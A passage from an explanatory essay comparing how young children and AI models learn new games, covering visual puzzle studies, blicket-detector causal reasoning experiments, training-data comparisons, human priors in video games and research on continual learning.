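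Younger children did well on puzzles with pictures. In *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), 42 children aged three to five saw a toy or household object change in colour, size, number or orientation. They then chose which of three pictures showed the same change to a different object. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the four models tested, did worse than the children when the change involved number or reflection, and better with colour and size.

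Two solved examples in the prompt didn't improve the models' scores, and neither did asking them to write instructions or code. They still failed when the researchers told them the rule in words. If a model has been told that the object should be reflected but still can't choose the reflected picture, it has probably misread the images, and another example won't help much with that.

The children also had help from a practice puzzle with feedback, and the researchers excluded any child who failed it three times. Another group of 20 children, who weren't first asked what had changed and how, did worse. In a harder version with more kinds of change, none of the ten children tested did better than chance, although adults could solve it. Yiu and colleagues designed the easier version around skills that three-year-olds are known to have, so its results can't show how children cope with new problems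 in general.

Some newer systems still struggle with vision. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, which tests visual details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of a line. In a version where models answered by drawing, such as tracing a path through a maze, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3%. On the main test, LLM Stats listed a score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6 as of June 2026, but the model's developer reported the figure and nobody had verified it.

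Wordle doesn't require vision if the model receives the colours as text. These picture tests have little bearing on whether a child would learn it more easily than a model, though they matter for many other games a child can play.

### Letting the learner experiment

Children also learn by trying things. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have studied this for more than two decades with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes any one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes several at once. Preschool children who watch demonstrations that fit the second rule often infer it, while adults tend to assume that one object is enough.

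Language models seem to share the adults' bias. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which models reliably found the rule that any one blicket works, but failed to find the rule that several must work together.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a version with four objects, and renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less recognisable. The player must find out which objects are nexioms and whether one nexiom is enough to turn on the machine or all of them are needed. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 possibilities. Each test has only two outcomes, on or off, so no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests.

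The players chose their own tests and decided when to stop. These are the numbers who found both the objects and the rule:

| Player | Any nexiom works | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
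| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult on the harder rule. When it succeeded, it needed about as many tests as people did, with an average of 10.4 compared with 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models lagged behind the "top" human players, but they defined that group as people who got everything right. The model runs repeated six arrangements four times each with almost no randomness, so GPT-5's 22 successes are weaker evidence than successes on 22 separate puzzles would be.

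The study included no children. Preschoolers did better than adults in the earlier experiments, so they might have done well here too, but those children watched demonstrations instead of choosing their own tests. Choosing made a large difference for adults. When all the nexioms were needed, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of other people's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded.

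### Changing the weights

Changing a model's weights usually takes far more material than a child ever gets. Krishnan's estimate of how much a person reads in a lifetime is a poor measure for a first grader, who has learned most of their language by listening.

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate used by BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Even at the higher rate, an eight-year-old has heard about 56 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the models that did worse than the eight-year-olds on symbols, on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token averages three quarters of a word, that is about 200,000 times as many words as the children had heard.

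This ratio exaggerates the gap in some ways. Llama's training text also taught it law, chemistry, programming and several languages, which an eight-year-old doesn't know. The child has also had years of sight, touch and conversation, which a word count leaves out. But these differences hardly account for a factor of 200,000, and no model trained on 56 million words can do everything an eight-year-old can do with language.

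People can learn some video games with far less practice than an AI system. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, discusses DQN, a reinforcement learning system that had learned dozens of Atari games. DQN practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with had about two. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, DQN still scored less than a tenth of the professional's score. *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, found that new players learned such games within minutes, and that reading the instructions or watching a skilled player first helped them.

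Later systems needed much less than 924 hours of practice, so that figure is not a fixed requirement of machine learning. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the median human benchmark across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play per game, although its results varied widely between games.

DQN also started with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before it sees a new game. Using its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels, with no further training. Training a model's weights looks inefficient even when the model starts with useful skills. The small transformer that learned a Sudoku technique needed thousands of times as many examples as successful human learners, although it had already practised the component tasks.

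The critics' claim that models need far more training than people is therefore well supported for pretraining and for many attempts to teach a small model by changing its weights. The claim is much weaker when someone explains a game to a strong model that is already trained.

### What the child already knows

A child who learns Wordle in five minutes can already read and spell. Those skills took years to learn, and a child without them can't play, however clearly an adult explains the colours. Pretraining is more like those years, so it is fairer to compare the five-minute lesson with a trained model reading the rules in its prompt.

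People also rely on earlier knowledge in games that seem to need none. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key. People finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then made versions that hid familiar cues, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain coloured blocks. People took more than 20 minutes on the versions that hid the most.

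The underlying game was the same, so much of the speed of people playing the original version came from what they already knew about ladders, keys and objects in general. An adult who masters a new video game in two minutes is relying partly on earlier learning. But people still finished the disguised game, which suggests that they have useful ways of learning even when most of the familiar cues are gone.

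People often object that the data comparison is unfair because it counts only the words a child has heard, when evolution has already done a kind of pretraining. Evolution has certainly shaped the brain's structure, and children seem to start with some expectations about objects and people.

Evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of Llama's training text, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it can carry at most two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over 1,000 times as much. If evolution explains the gap, it must be mainly by providing a better way to learn, because the genome has little room for stored facts.

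Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He accepted that evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He took this as a sign that people have a better learning method.

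Sutskever's argument is partly convincing, but mathematics and programming draw on older abilities, such as language and planning, that evolution could have improved. A game like Wordle is only a few years old, but every skill it needs is much older. His argument also concerns how people and models learn over years of training, so it doesn't predict how well a trained model will follow the rules of a new game.

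### Remembering the lesson

A child who learns Wordle today will still know how to play tomorrow, but a model that learned a game from a prompt has to be given the rules again in its next conversation, because its weights haven't changed. Researchers use the term continual learning for the ability to keep learning new skills without losing earlier ones.

Patel made this a central objection to forecasts of imminent AGI in his 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He imagines a teacher giving saxophone lessons to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. Patel argues that no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, because people learn it by playing, listening and adjusting.

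Updating the weights as the model works is the obvious remedy, but it can damage what the model already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers' own method changes only the few memory entries most relevant to each new fact. With it, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned about as much.

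That is a large improvement, but teaching a model facts is easier than teaching it a skill. In RELIC, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned two small Gemma models on grammars and strings, with each string labelled valid or invalid, and the models' accuracy didn't improve significantly. The training data didn't include the steps for working out the answers, so better data might have helped.

Many developers avoid the problem by saving text instead of changing the weights. A model can keep a long conversation in its context, the text it can process at once, or write notes to read later. For a word game, saved text could preserve nearly everything that matters, since a model can write down the rules and any strategies it has found. In MazeBench's ice maze, GPT-6 Astra reused a rule long after learning it.

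A model can't always use the text it has available. The grammars and strings in RELIC took up only a small part of the models' context windows, but the models still failed to combine the right rules. Notes are least useful for skills that are hard to describe, which is why Patel chose the saxophone as his example. He accepted that written summaries work reasonably well for programming, where much of the knowledge is already text.

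One advantage models have over children is that a developer can train a model once and give the result to everyone, while a school has to teach each child to read separately. If training a model takes 7,200 games of Wordle and a million people then use it, that is less than one practice game for every hundred users. By this measure, models can need much less teaching than children, even if each lesson takes far more material.

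This works best for skills that many people want and that developers know about in advance. If a family invents a game, no developer will have trained the model on it. The model has to rely on the prompt and its saved notes, while the children will remember the game the next time they play.
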